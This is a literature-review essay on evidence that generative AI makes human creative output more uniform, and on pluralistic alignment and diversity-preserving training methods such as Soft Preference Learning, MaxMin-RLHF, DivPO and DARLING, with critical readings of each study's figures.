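*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies and found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity when people used AI. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.334). If similarity scores follow bell curves of equal width, a random AI-assisted piece would have a higher similarity score than a random unaided piece about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect. The result held up in checks for publication bias.

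*Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the effect was strongest when people proposed solutions to a defined problem, such as improving public transport. A defined problem has fewer sensible answers, so people may be more likely to accept the model's first suggestion. There was no strong evidence that the size of the effect differed between writing, visual art and very open tasks such as listing uses for a paperclip.

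De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that the convergence continues after people stop using AI. This would be more worrying than Padmakumar and He's result, in which the writers' own passages did not change. But the finding comes from a small group of studies, and both results may be right, because Padmakumar and He looked only at essays written with the model's help.

The meta-analysis included only comparisons between people with AI and people without it, so it can't show whether the models became narrow during pretraining, SFT or preference training.

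Dolan also describes an experiment in which Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave the same verbal creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people. The chatbots' answers were significantly more alike than the people's, a human comparison that the main studies of Infinity-Chat lacked. This makes it more plausible that the work of people who write with models converges partly because the models' output is so similar, though it doesn't show which training stage made it similar.

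### Has published writing become more uniform?

The largest study of writing outside the laboratory is *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. Its three parts cover more than 880,000 texts, but only half of the first part observes how real writing changed over time. In the rest, the researchers had models rewrite existing texts.

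In the observational half of their study, Sourati and colleagues examined Reddit stories, local news articles and abstracts of computer science preprints from 2018 to 2023 or 2024. For each month, they measured how much the texts differed in complexity, using four measures of vocabulary and one of sentence structure. This variation declined in all three collections after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

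The timing is only weak evidence that ChatGPT caused the decline in variation. Variation among the abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT's release, although it then fell nearly three times as fast. Neither the abstracts nor the Reddit stories showed a significant immediate drop. The news articles did, but few reporters could have adopted ChatGPT that quickly, so a change at the news site may be a better explanation.

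Sourati and colleagues also tested whether the share of texts that a detector classified as AI-written predicted later changes in variation. It did for the abstracts and Reddit stories but not for the news articles. The Reddit result is fragile because its statistical model uses the previous 20 months of both series, so it fits 41 coefficients to about 62 months of data, only two years of which come after ChatGPT's release.

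Several other changes could produce the same trend. Different people may have started posting, or more researchers may have started writing about the same subject. Texts may have become more uniform in length, which would affect most of the vocabulary measures. The detector measures how predictable a text is, so if people's own writing became more formulaic, the estimated share of AI text could rise while variation fell.

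The rewriting tests provide better evidence of cause. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro to polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts, all written before ChatGPT. They report significant reductions in variation of 21% to 50%, but variation among the abstracts rose by 23% when Llama 3 corrected their grammar. The tests also didn't let writers choose which changes to keep. Jo and Raghavan's results suggest that those choices would restore some of the variety.

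### Lost clues about the writer

The second part of the study tests whether polishing removes clues about who wrote a text. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to predict writers' personality, age, gender, politics, empathy and moral values from original texts, then applied them to rewritten versions. Accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by between 0.05 and 0.09. The classifiers were often only a little better than chance on the original texts, so even these small drops could remove much of their advantage. For personality, accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.60 when chance was 0.51, a loss of 39% of the advantage over chance. The loss for age was 85%.

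The classifiers were trained only on original texts, so these results don't show that the information is gone. A classifier trained on rewritten texts might find other clues. In the third part of the study, which covers individual clues, many associations between words and traits were no longer statistically significant after rewriting. Some of these hardly changed, such as the correlation between extraversion and pronouns, which fell only from 0.064 to 0.055. Others weakened much more, such as the link between gender and negative emotion words.

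The classifiers' mistakes also leaned in one direction, more often labelling the writers of polished texts as older, male and Democratic. If these labels reflect the style accurately, polishing moves people's writing toward that of one kind of person rather than that of the average person. But the political labels come from speeches in the US Congress over more than a century, so a classifier may have learned differences between periods as well as parties.

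Sourati and colleagues suggest that both pretraining and the preferences of a limited group of raters cause the narrowing, but they did not compare training stages.

In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening in the AI Era*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues propose that models make wording more varied but ideas more alike. They tested this with personal statements from 372,793 college applicants. Their hypothesis resembles what Karouzos and colleagues found in Olmo 3's stories.

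### Poor prose or too much of it?

Readers may be tired of model prose because they see so much of it, not because it is poor. If so, a model with a billion readers needs far more variety than any single author.

Suppose a reader sees 20 texts a day from one model, which uses a favourite phrase in 2% of them. She will see that phrase about 146 times a year. If 1,000 authors wrote those texts instead, each using a different favourite phrase in 2% of their texts, she would see any one of those phrases about once every seven years. Only the model's habit becomes annoying, even though each author is just as repetitive.

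Ordinary preference data would miss this problem because a rater compares two responses without seeing the thousands of similar ones that other users will get. A model could win nearly every comparison and still become tiresome. Doshi and Hauser's results fit this account, since their readers saw only six stories each and rated the assisted ones higher. Overexposure might also help explain why people in Maerten and colleagues' study disliked pictures with the "AI look", if they had already seen too many of them.

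But overexposure is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Clark and colleagues found hard-to-read sentences in recent models' writing, and these could bother someone who had never read a chatbot's prose.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the source of the texts and how many people read. Over several weeks, some readers would get 5 texts and others 100, all from one model, one human author or many authors. The texts would have similar ratings from people with little exposure to AI writing. At the end, everyone would rate the same new texts by the model and the single author.

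If overexposure is the problem, heavy readers of the model should rate its new texts lower than light readers do, and the same should be true of the single author and her readers. If the prose is poor, even light readers should rate it below good human writing, and reading more should make less difference. The researchers would also need to ask readers which texts they thought were AI-written, because people who learn to recognise a model's style may rate its texts lower just because a machine wrote them.

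Developers could fix poor prose with better training data or clearer rating instructions. But if readers dislike the style because they have seen too much of it, a new house style would help only until they tired of that one too. Similarly, when models were barred from using their most common names, they repeated others.

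## Pluralistic alignment methods and how they perform

No single style suits everyone, and readers tire of even a good one. Pluralistic alignment aims to design models that serve people with different values and tastes. Researchers have proposed several versions of this goal, and a method that achieves one can fail at another.

### Three aims that can conflict

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three aims. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, illustrates them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In the survey's invented figures, 50% of people want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access.

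Overton pluralism means presenting every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if it has suggestive but inconclusive evidence or if large parts of the population agree with it. Here the model would describe all three positions. Steerable pluralism means faithfully adopting a requested perspective. If a user asks for an answer that puts people with limited mobility first, the model should reason from that priority throughout. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population does, so the model would support a broad expansion in half of its responses.

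A model that lists all three positions every time achieves the Overton aim but not the distributional one, because people answering the survey each pick one position. If a model matches the survey, someone who asks once hears only one position. Either model might still argue badly for limited mobility when asked. A bland middle position doesn't achieve the Overton aim. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a benchmark in which models that covered more viewpoints tended to be less politically neutral.

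Matching a population's distribution of views can also serve individuals worse than always taking the most common position. If the model picks positions at random in the survey's proportions, it matches a randomly chosen user's view 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). A model that always supports a broad expansion matches it 50% of the time.

Someone must also choose the population, since a city's residents, drivers and shopkeepers would give different targets. Wu and Bodhwani show that a perfect overall match can hide large errors about groups. Suppose a city has two districts of equal size, and 80% of people in one and 20% in the other support the plan. A model that swaps the two figures still matches the city's 50–50 split. Checking smaller groups would reveal the error, but each group would have fewer respondents. Wu and Bodhwani accept demographic labels for defining and checking a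 population, but not as evidence of what any member thinks. Such labels are probably worse guides to taste, since people of the same age and income can like different poems.

Sorensen and colleagues also tested whether tuned models are further from human survey answers than base models are. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For American answers to a global opinion survey, the distance was 0.37 for the base version of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 0.53 for the tuned version. The tuned model was also further away in nearly every other comparison. These results don't show that preference training caused the increase, because the distance also rose from 0.38 for the original LLaMA to 0.41 for Alpaca and 0.52 for Tulu. Developers made both from LLaMA using SFT alone, although the paper labels them RLHF models.

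### Rewarding variety separately

Slocum and colleagues' method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the two parts of the KL penalty separate weights. It maximises

average score + α · H(p) − β · H(p, p₀)

Here H(p) is the entropy of the trained model's responses, and H(p, p₀) = −Σ p(y) log p₀(y) is high when the trained model gives responses that were unlikely under the starting model. (This α is unrelated to the strength of typicality bias.) Setting α equal to β gives ordinary RLHF. The best attainable model is

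p\*(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(β/α) · e^(r(y)/α)

so α alone controls how much training amplifies differences in score. The table applies this to the question about streets, assuming that the starting model gives all three answers equally often, that β is 0.1, and that the scores exactly reflect the survey shares.

| Entropy weight α | Broad expansion | With exemptions | Current access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary RLHF) | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.01% |
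| 0.2 | 91.9% | 7.1% | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |

Raising α resembles sampling at a higher temperature, but it acts on whole responses. Ordinary temperature flattens the probabilities for every token, even where only one token makes sense. In Slocum and colleagues' example, a DPO model asked for stories about a doctor kept naming her Amelia. At a temperature of 1.4, one of its stories broke down into fragments of code. A model trained with α at twice β gave the doctors different names and stayed mostly coherent.

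The paper's main test used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained for the study and compared 16 responses to each of 500 requests. It paired three measures of variety with three of quality. The paper's method gave a better trade-off than DPO at higher temperatures in all nine pairings, and also beat the other sampling methods tested in six. On hard grade-school maths problems, where a problem counted as solved if any of 128 attempts was correct, the method beat standard DPO by 10% and DPO at a higher temperature by 4%. Standard DPO was best on easy and medium problems.

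Quality eventually fell as α rose, and values between β and 1 gave the best results. The setting that in theory matches raters' shares therefore did not perform best. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noise in the preference data is one reason.

Any method that matches a population's answers will also copy its mistakes. If 20% of people falsely believed that goldfish forget everything after three seconds, a model that matched the population would repeat the mistake one time in five. Sorensen and colleagues suggest matching only reasonable answers, which works well for established facts. On contested questions, though, whoever decides which answers are reasonable also decides which minorities the model represents.

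Soft Preference Learning also can't recover information lost in the scores, so it would still give the three groups of poetry readers too many couplets.

### Learning a spread of scores

Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, keeps some of that lost information by giving each response a range of scores. In one version, each response has a mean μ and a spread σ, and the predicted chance that A beats B is

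Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability given to each rater's actual choice. Another version gives each response a probability for each of several fixed scores, then adds up the chances that A's score is higher, counting a tie as half a win.

Comparisons can reveal the spread because their results are less predictable when a response is divisive. Suppose a plain goldfish poem and a strange one both have a mean of 0, but the plain poem has a spread of 0.5 and the strange one has a spread of 3. Against a weak poem with a mean of −2 and a spread of 0.5, the plain poem wins 99.8% of the time and the strange one wins about 75%.

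To measure hidden disagreement across a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate

r² = variance of μ / (variance of μ + average σ²)

A value near 1 means that most of the variation comes from the responses rather than from disagreement about them. The measure was tested on a dataset in which raters judged how helpful chatbot responses were in half the comparisons and how harmless they were in the other half. The value was 0.89 for helpfulness, 0.77 for harmlessness and 0.53 for both together, although the reward model never saw which instruction a rater had followed. The measure can therefore detect disagreement without labels showing which instruction was used. However, two sets of instructions may differ more sharply than two readers' tastes.

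The image reward model HPSv3 also learns a spread, but its developers treat it as noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the spread to avoid responses that look good by one standard and terrible by another, scoring each response at the 1st percentile of its range. They tested this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. For the version with fixed scores, the rate was 32% using the mean and 13% using the 1st percentile. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

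This cautious scoring is sensible for safety but would worsen the problem of taste, because it marks down the strange poem for displeasing some readers. A developer could instead score each poem near the top of its range, which would favour poems that some people love, but the jailbreak tests didn't measure how well that would work. The spread also doesn't show which readers would love the strange poem, so a model can't use it to choose for one person.

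### Serving the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, learn a separate reward model for each group of raters and train the language model for whichever group it serves worst. The objective is to choose the p that maximises

min over groups u of [ Σ p(y) · r_u(y) ] − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

where r_u is the reward model for group u. The groups come from people's choices, which avoids using demographics as a proxy for taste. The developer sets the number of groups and starts with that many reward models. The algorithm assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts all her choices, retrains each reward model on its own raters, and repeats until it converges. Reinforcement learning then begins. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average score and updates the language model to raise that score.

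In a small test with film reviews written by GPT-2, 80% of the simulated raters preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. The two groups were easy to reconcile because their preferences didn't conflict.

The larger test used a 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model and raters simulated by GPT-4. When the two groups were equally large, an ordinary reward model correctly predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy fell to 42%, worse than guessing. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original Tulu 2's when judging by each group's preferences. The figures are averages over three pairs of groups.

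| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| One reward model, groups equal | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| One reward model, first group 2 times larger | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| One reward model, first group 6 times larger | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| One reward model, first group 10 times larger | 55.0% | 45.4% |

Serving the second group did not measurably worsen results for the first. But MaxMin-RLHF learned its reward models from equal numbers of users in each group, so the fairest comparison is with the second row, where the advantage for the second group is only about four points. Each test used 50 prompts, so a gap that small could be due to chance.

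The objective also assumes that scores from different groups are comparable. But adding five points to all of one group's scores could change which group counts as worst off without changing any predicted choice, so preference comparisons alone can't identify the worst-off group.

Helping the worst-off group doesn't necessarily produce variety either. Suppose each of the three groups of poetry readers values its favourite form at 1, couplets at 0.4 and the other forms at 0. An equal mix of the three favourites gives each group an average of 0.33, so without a KL penalty, maximising the objective would produce only couplets. If readers valued couplets at only 0.1, it would produce the equal mix. Whether the method favours a bland compromise therefore depends on how much people like that compromise.

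Developers don't have to choose between the average and the worst-off group. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of rules that combine people's utilities u_i as

( (1/n) · Σ u_i^(1−s) )^(1/(1−s))

At s = 0 the score is the plain average of the readers' utilities, and as s grows it approaches the lowest utility. A poem that one reader values at 0.9 and another at 0.1 scores 0.50 at s = 0 but 0.18 at s = 2, while a poem that both value at 0.45 scores 0.45 at either setting. Another option is to give each reward its own weight. *MPO* (2025) discusses this option alongside MaxMin-RLHF and finds practical limitations in both. Someone still has to choose s or the weights, and the preference data can't determine that choice.

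### Setting the mix of perspectives directly

Dierking and colleagues let the developer specify how often each perspective should appear. Let m(s) be the share of the model's responses that express perspective s, and t(s) the target share. With the paper's symbols converted, the objective is to maximise

average score − β · KL(p ‖ p₀) − λ · KL(m ‖ t)

where λ sets how strictly the model must follow the target. Dierking and colleagues prove that at the optimum,

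m\*(s) ∝ m_RLHF(s)^(1−w) · t(s)^w, with w = λ / (λ + β)

where m_RLHF(s) is the share that ordinary RLHF would produce. For the question about streets, ordinary RLHF at β = 0.1 gives shares of 99.4%, 0.6% and 0.01%. With a target of 50%, 30% and 20% and λ = 0.9, the shares become about 64%, 24% and 11%.

They also prove that the extra penalty leaves the relative frequencies of responses within each perspective exactly as RLHF would make them. It can therefore restore a range of opinions without restoring variety in how the model expresses each one. For example, if the perspectives were forms of poetry, a third of the goldfish poems could be haiku, but those haiku could all be nearly identical.

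In the practical version, stance-distribution matching, one model judge decides which requests involve a given value, and another rates each response from 1 to 7 between the value's two extremes. A response earns extra reward if its rating has recently been rarer than the target requires, and loses reward if it has been more common. Measuring the mix separately for each request would take too many samples, so the method pools ratings across all relevant requests. A model could then match a 50–50 target by always supporting car-free streets and always opposing bus lanes. Dierking and colleagues consider pooling the more natural goal, but it doesn't ensure that people asking about the same issue get a range of stances.

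Two runs tested the method. Each rewarded one side of one cultural value and set a target mix for another. In the first, the rewarded side, competitive achievement, rose from 43% to 97% of default answers, while the KL divergence from the target mix of attitudes to hierarchy fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, indulgence rose from 82% to 91%, and the divergence for individualism fell from 1.12 to 0.67. The results suggest that a developer can strongly favor one side of one value while moving another value toward a chosen mix. But the comparisons are with each model before training, not with a run that left out the new penalty.

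In the run on individualism, most of the improvement came from a drop in neutral answers, from 24% to 14%. Both targets set the share of 4 ratings to zero, and the judge gave a 4 to answers that either took no position or gave both sides real weight. Training toward these targets therefore discouraged the balanced answers that Overton pluralism calls for. Dierking and colleagues chose the targets themselves and leave open how developers should choose them.

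### Giving raters different answers to choose from

All of these methods depend on which responses raters get to compare. If every candidate poem is in rhymed couplets, raters can't show a preference for haiku. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) argues that this lack of variety is the main obstacle in current preference data, and introduces a new dataset to address it.

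The researchers first surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as one for travel recommendations. For each request, people chose among a default response from Llama 3.3 and three responses that the researchers had edited to express different values. Most sets of responses varied along one of two dimensions from cross-national research on values: secular versus traditional, and self-expression versus economic and physical security. People's preferences varied widely in every country. In English, all 21 models tested leaned toward secular values and self-expression, and their range covered only 41% of people's scores.

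Part of the contrast comes from sample size. Each person made only about seven choices per dimension, so people's scores would vary with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on the 0 to 1 scale even if everyone chose at random among the three edited responses. The models' scores were averaged over more requests, so they varied less by chance. But chance can't explain why all 21 models leaned the same way.

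Raters usually see at most four candidate responses, which developers usually sample independently from a model. On average, a set of four sampled this way included a response with traditional values 15% of the time and one that emphasised security 30% of the time. A higher temperature didn't reliably help. Zhang and colleagues instead asked the model to write four responses at once that represented diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. The figures rose to 60% and 53%, although the prompt didn't name either value.

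An experiment tested whether this helps training, using prompts from PRISM and three sets of candidate responses: independent samples from one model, PRISM's original independent samples from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples from one model that was asked for different answers. A GPT-4o judge always picked the response closer to a given value. Models fine-tuned on either set of independent samples beat their original versions on that value only about half the time, which is no better than chance. Models fine-tuned on the negatively correlated samples won around 70% to 90% of the time.

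The experiment shows that the models could learn a value, but it doesn't show that people preferred the results, because the same judge labelled the training data and scored the results. It still supports the main argument well, because only the candidates changed. It also suggests a limit on every method described so far, since a better objective can't recover preferences that the raters had no chance to express.

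Zhang and colleagues then used this sampling to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the same responses for 2,582 of the prompts, so researchers can measure disagreement directly. The median participant took part in 26 conversations, compared with 6 among PRISM's raters, which makes the dataset more useful for learning individual preferences.

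### Learning from many people's answers

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) uses no preference scores. Its training data cover more than 90 tasks in which many answers are possible, including survey responses, people's preferences between chatbots, poems in a given format and random draws from probability distributions. Each training example has a description of the task followed by several answers from the same person or process, in random order. A base model learns by SFT to predict each answer. It has only the description when predicting the first answer, so it does best by spreading its probability over all the answers that fit. For later answers, it can also use the earlier ones to adjust to that person or process.

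The researchers first tested how well ordinary chat models adjust in this way. The chat models were significantly less accurate than their base models in 35 of 76 comparisons, more accurate in 7, and about the same in most of the rest. On general ability tests, the chat models mostly matched or beat their base models. These results add to the evidence that post-training weakens steerability, but they don't isolate the effect of the preference stage.

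On tasks from data sources left out of training, Spectrum Tuning gave better probabilities than the base model in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons. Its accuracy was significantly higher in 3, lower in 2 and about the same in 10. In the World Values Survey task, models predicted a person's next answer from up to 21 earlier ones. Spectrum-tuned Gemma gave the person's actual answer a typical probability of about 26%, compared with 22% for the base model and under 2% for the chat model. But its best guess was right 42.6% of the time, hardly more often than the base model's (42.1%) or the chat model's (40.4%).

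The method therefore represents the range of possible answers much better than chat models do, but it is hardly better at guessing one person's answer. The ordinary Gemma chat model was more accurate at predicting which chatbot response someone would prefer, at 44.6% against 38.6%. The comparison with base models also shows that much of the benefit comes from keeping an ability that ordinary post-training weakens.

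### From values to taste

Some of these methods suit taste better than they suit values, and others suit it worse. There is less reason to let the majority overrule minority tastes, such as a liking for haiku, than minority answers about facts, which can be wrong. But writing can still be clumsy, and a method that preserves unusual poems may also preserve bad ones.

Setting a target is harder for taste than for opinions. National surveys record what people think about religion or work, but Sorensen and colleagues note that for many open-ended requests there may be no data on how often people give each response. Even with such data, the target would describe what people write, which may differ from what they want to read. Stance-distribution matching also needs a judge that can place each response on a scale. Responses about hierarchy can be placed between two opposite positions, but poems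 differ in form, tone, imagery and subject, and model judges have a mixed record on creative writing.

Soft Preference Learning and Spectrum Tuning should carry over more easily because they don't need a list of perspectives. Slocum and colleagues' doctor stories are weak evidence that Soft Preference Learning works for fiction. Negatively correlated sampling could also help, but its prompt asked for diverse values, so a developer collecting preferences about poems would have to ask for differences in form or style instead, and check that the model's four poems differed in ways that readers care about.

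Evaluations of pluralism in creative work are only starting to appear. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 studies with a clear pluralistic aim and a defined human population for comparison, most of them about opinions and values. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) compares stories with individual human responses to find events, relationships and forms of expression that models fail to produce. It also describes a test by Majer and colleagues that groups the points people make in book reviews and checks how many of them a model's reviews cover. Such tests can identify human ideas that models leave out, but they don't measure whether a particular reader wanted those ideas.

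Most requests for a poem come from one person, so the aim is usually to suit that person. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalization as steerable pluralism, while Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a separate goal, because predicting one user's preferences doesn't show that a model represents a population. Their distinction means that a model could serve every reader well and still have a narrow default taste. Learning what each reader likes is difficult. For new users, the PAMELA image predictor did little better than chance on pictures that people disagreed about.

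Overton pluralism offers a way around this. Existing methods mostly put several views into one response. Modular Pluralism, for example, merges comments from models trained on different communities, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to produce the range of views on its own. Combining views suits a question about streets, but a poem that combined a haiku, a ballad and a prose poem would probably please nobody. Sorensen and colleagues' definition also allows a set of separate responses, so a model could offer three short goldfish poems and let the reader choose. This wouldn't require her age, group or past ratings, but the model would have to write three poems that are both good and different.

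## Training for variety and a distinctive taste

People who complain that models are bland often want both variety, such as three good poems in different styles, and a single distinctive style that readers would always recognise. These goals call for different training, and progress toward one can undo the other.

### Learning more from unusual winners

Ordinary DPO training often pairs the highest-scoring response in a pool with the lowest-scoring one. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivPO, which instead takes the most unusual of the high-scoring responses as the winner and the most typical of the low-scoring ones as the loser. A setting called ρ determines how far below the top score a response can fall and still count as high-scoring. At ρ = 0, the method is ordinary DPO. A response can count as unusual because the model gave it a low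 probability, its words are rare in the pool, or a model judge picked it out.

In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to invent random people, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Before the new training, it named more than 10% of them Astrid. Lanchantin and colleagues then trained it with DPO and, separately, with DivPO, collecting fresh responses during training. On average, 8.5% of the names, cities and occupations were distinct with DPO, compared with 54.1% with DivPO. The researchers describe this as 45.6% more diversity, but that is the difference in percentage points, and the DivPO figure is more than six times the DPO one. This may be too much variety, since the DivPO model produced about 5,200 first names and 6,500 occupations for 10,000 people, probably more than 10,000 real people would have.

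The paper's 74.6% increase in story variety over DPO was measured on lists of five keywords for a story. The gain was much smaller when Llama turned the keywords into paragraph-long stories. The same setting then gave 15% more distinct words than DPO with a 2% lower score from the reward model, which is still a good trade.

In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (2025), Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues keep the usual preference pairs but give more weight to those whose winning story is unusual. Their data come from a Reddit forum where many people write stories for the same prompt and readers vote on them. They multiply each pair's DPO loss by δ, the winner's average embedding distance from the other stories for that prompt. They rescale δ so that the least unusual story gets 0 and the weights add up to the number of stories.

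Suppose a prompt has four goldfish poems. Three are in couplets and are 0.2 apart from one another, and the fourth is a prose poem 0.8 away from each of them. Each poem in couplets has an average distance of 0.4 from the other poems, and the prose poem has an average of 0.8. If the rescaling is linear, the weights are 0, 0, 0 and 4, so the model learns nothing from any pair in which a poem in couplets was preferred. Chung and colleagues ran into this problem when they allowed at most four stories per prompt, and quality dropped. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 fixed it but reduced variety somewhat.

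The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range* reports that with the full dataset, variety rose 23% while quality fell 5%, as scored by a reward model trained on the Reddit votes. In a blind comparison of sets of four stories, evaluators always found the new model's sets more varied than GPT-4o's. They said the best story was in the new model's set 68% of the time and in GPT-4o's 24%. Compared with ordinary DPO, the new model was more varied in 62% of comparisons and less varied in 26%, with no significant difference in quality.

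The evaluators were five of the paper's authors, and they read summaries, so the test gives little evidence about prose. Asking which set has the best story also favours sets of uneven quality, even if their average story is no better. A less prominent result may matter more. Even ordinary DPO on the Reddit stories gave more variety than GPT-4o did when told to make each story different from the last. Chung and colleagues suggest this is because the training data had many human answers to each prompt.

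### Multiplying quality by difference

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, lower the reward for responses that the model repeats. In their method, called DARLING, the model writes several responses to a request, and a classifier trained on human labels decides which of them mean essentially the same thing. The reward for each response is

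quality score × share of the other responses that differ from it

Li and colleagues illustrate this with four jokes about programming, two of which rely on the double meaning of "bug". Each bug joke differs from two of the other three, so the method multiplies its quality score by 2/3. The other two jokes keep their full scores. If the bug jokes score 0.9 and one of the others scores 0.7, their rewards are 0.6 and 0.7, so training favours the slightly weaker but less common joke.

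This changes the mix of outputs that training produces. For example, a model might write only two kinds of goldfish poem, with scores of 1.0 and 0.8. Whichever kind becomes too common gets less reward, so without a KL penalty the shares settle in proportion to the scores, at 56% and 44%. If both kinds were equally common at the start, ordinary RLHF with a KL coefficient of 0.1 would instead produce shares of 88% and 12%.

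The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, compares each response's score with the average for its group, and here the score was based only on quality.

| Training | Win rate on general requests | Creative writing (Elo) | Distinct answers per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.9% | 636 | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 659 | 2.08 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 639 | 4.34 |
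| DARLING | 55.2% | 905 | 5.49 |

GRPO removed more than half of the variety, while DARLING kept all of it and scored higher on quality. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, DARLING raised the number of distinct answers from 2.95 to 4.26. These results are strong evidence that a model can improve without losing variety. But all the quality scores came from model judges, so the results don't show whether readers would agree.

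One of the paper's own examples suggests that training for variety can make answers more varied but less suited to the request. A user asks for one shop to try for a leather wallet and adds that she doesn't need to hear the whole thought process. The original Llama 3.3 answered "Amazon" all four times. The DARLING version suggested Bellroy twice and Fossil and Coach once each, but it explained its choice at length every time.

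### One model with several roles

DARLING makes a model more varied whether or not the user wants variety. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model whose variety can be turned on or off. During training, the model answers each request six times, each time with a different role number in the system prompt, as in "You are role 3". An answer whose quality score passes a threshold earns a bonus for its embedding distance from the most similar of the other five. The threshold depends on how well the untrained model did on the same request. Penalties discourage tricks such as switching languages or writing at great length. After training, a developer can use the six role numbers to get six different answers, or leave them out to get a single ordinary one.

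When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 18 different answers before this training and 40 after it. The table shows quality and variety on NoveltyBench, a set of requests that each have many possible answers.

| Starting model | Quality before | Quality after | Variety before | Variety after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.58 | 5.47 | 0.224 | 0.470 |
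| Qwen3-8B with written reasoning | 4.90 | 3.39 | 0.258 | 0.800 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.80 | 6.17 | 0.312 | 0.392 |
| GLM-4-9B | 4.14 | 2.70 | 0.408 | 0.521 |

Variety rose in all four cases, but quality fell in two, including the one where variety rose by far the most. The paper says its method beats all the others on quality and variety together. The charts behind that claim measure quality as accuracy on tests such as school mathematics, run without a role number, so they don't show how good the varied answers were.

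The threshold may be part of the problem, because an answer can earn the bonus while scoring below the untrained model's average. The threshold equals the lowest of the untrained model's five scores plus a fraction, α, of the gap between its average and highest scores. If those scores are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and α is 0.5, the threshold is 3 and the average is 4.

In one printed example, the user asks for a well-received book that often appears on lists of top books. The untrained Qwen model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times, which was already a very good answer. The six roles named *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *To Kill a Mockingbird*, *The Night Tiger*, *The Midnight Library* and *The Great Gatsby*. That added five books, but four of the six titles involve night, so the model seems to have developed a new pattern.

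*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 conference paper, found that stories still converged on the same emotional arcs and types of opening after training designed to preserve variety. Embedding distance would hardly register such similarities. Length also affects which responses count as diverse, so *Diverse, not Short* matches lengths when selecting preference pairs. Rewarding a measure of variety will increase whatever it measures, which may not be what readers notice.

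Some methods draw on the variety of base models instead. *CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) trains a tuned model to insert markers where its writing becomes more like a base model's. People rated the resulting writing more creative than the ordinary tuned model's in 70.3% of cases. Higher creativity ratings don't necessarily mean that people liked the writing more, since preference hardly correlated with originality in West and Potts's poetry contests. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* first trains the base model further on creative writing, because reinforcement learning can only build on what a model can already write.

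### Asking for five poems and their probabilities

Changing the prompt can also increase variety, without any training. *Verbalized Sampling*, the paper that attributes mode collapse to raters' liking for familiar text, proposes asking for several responses and a probability for each. For example, the user puts "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities" before "Tell me a joke about coffee". The reasoning is that a collapsed model gives the most typical answer to any request, and the most typical answer to a request for a set of jokes with probabilities contains several jokes instead of one particular joke.

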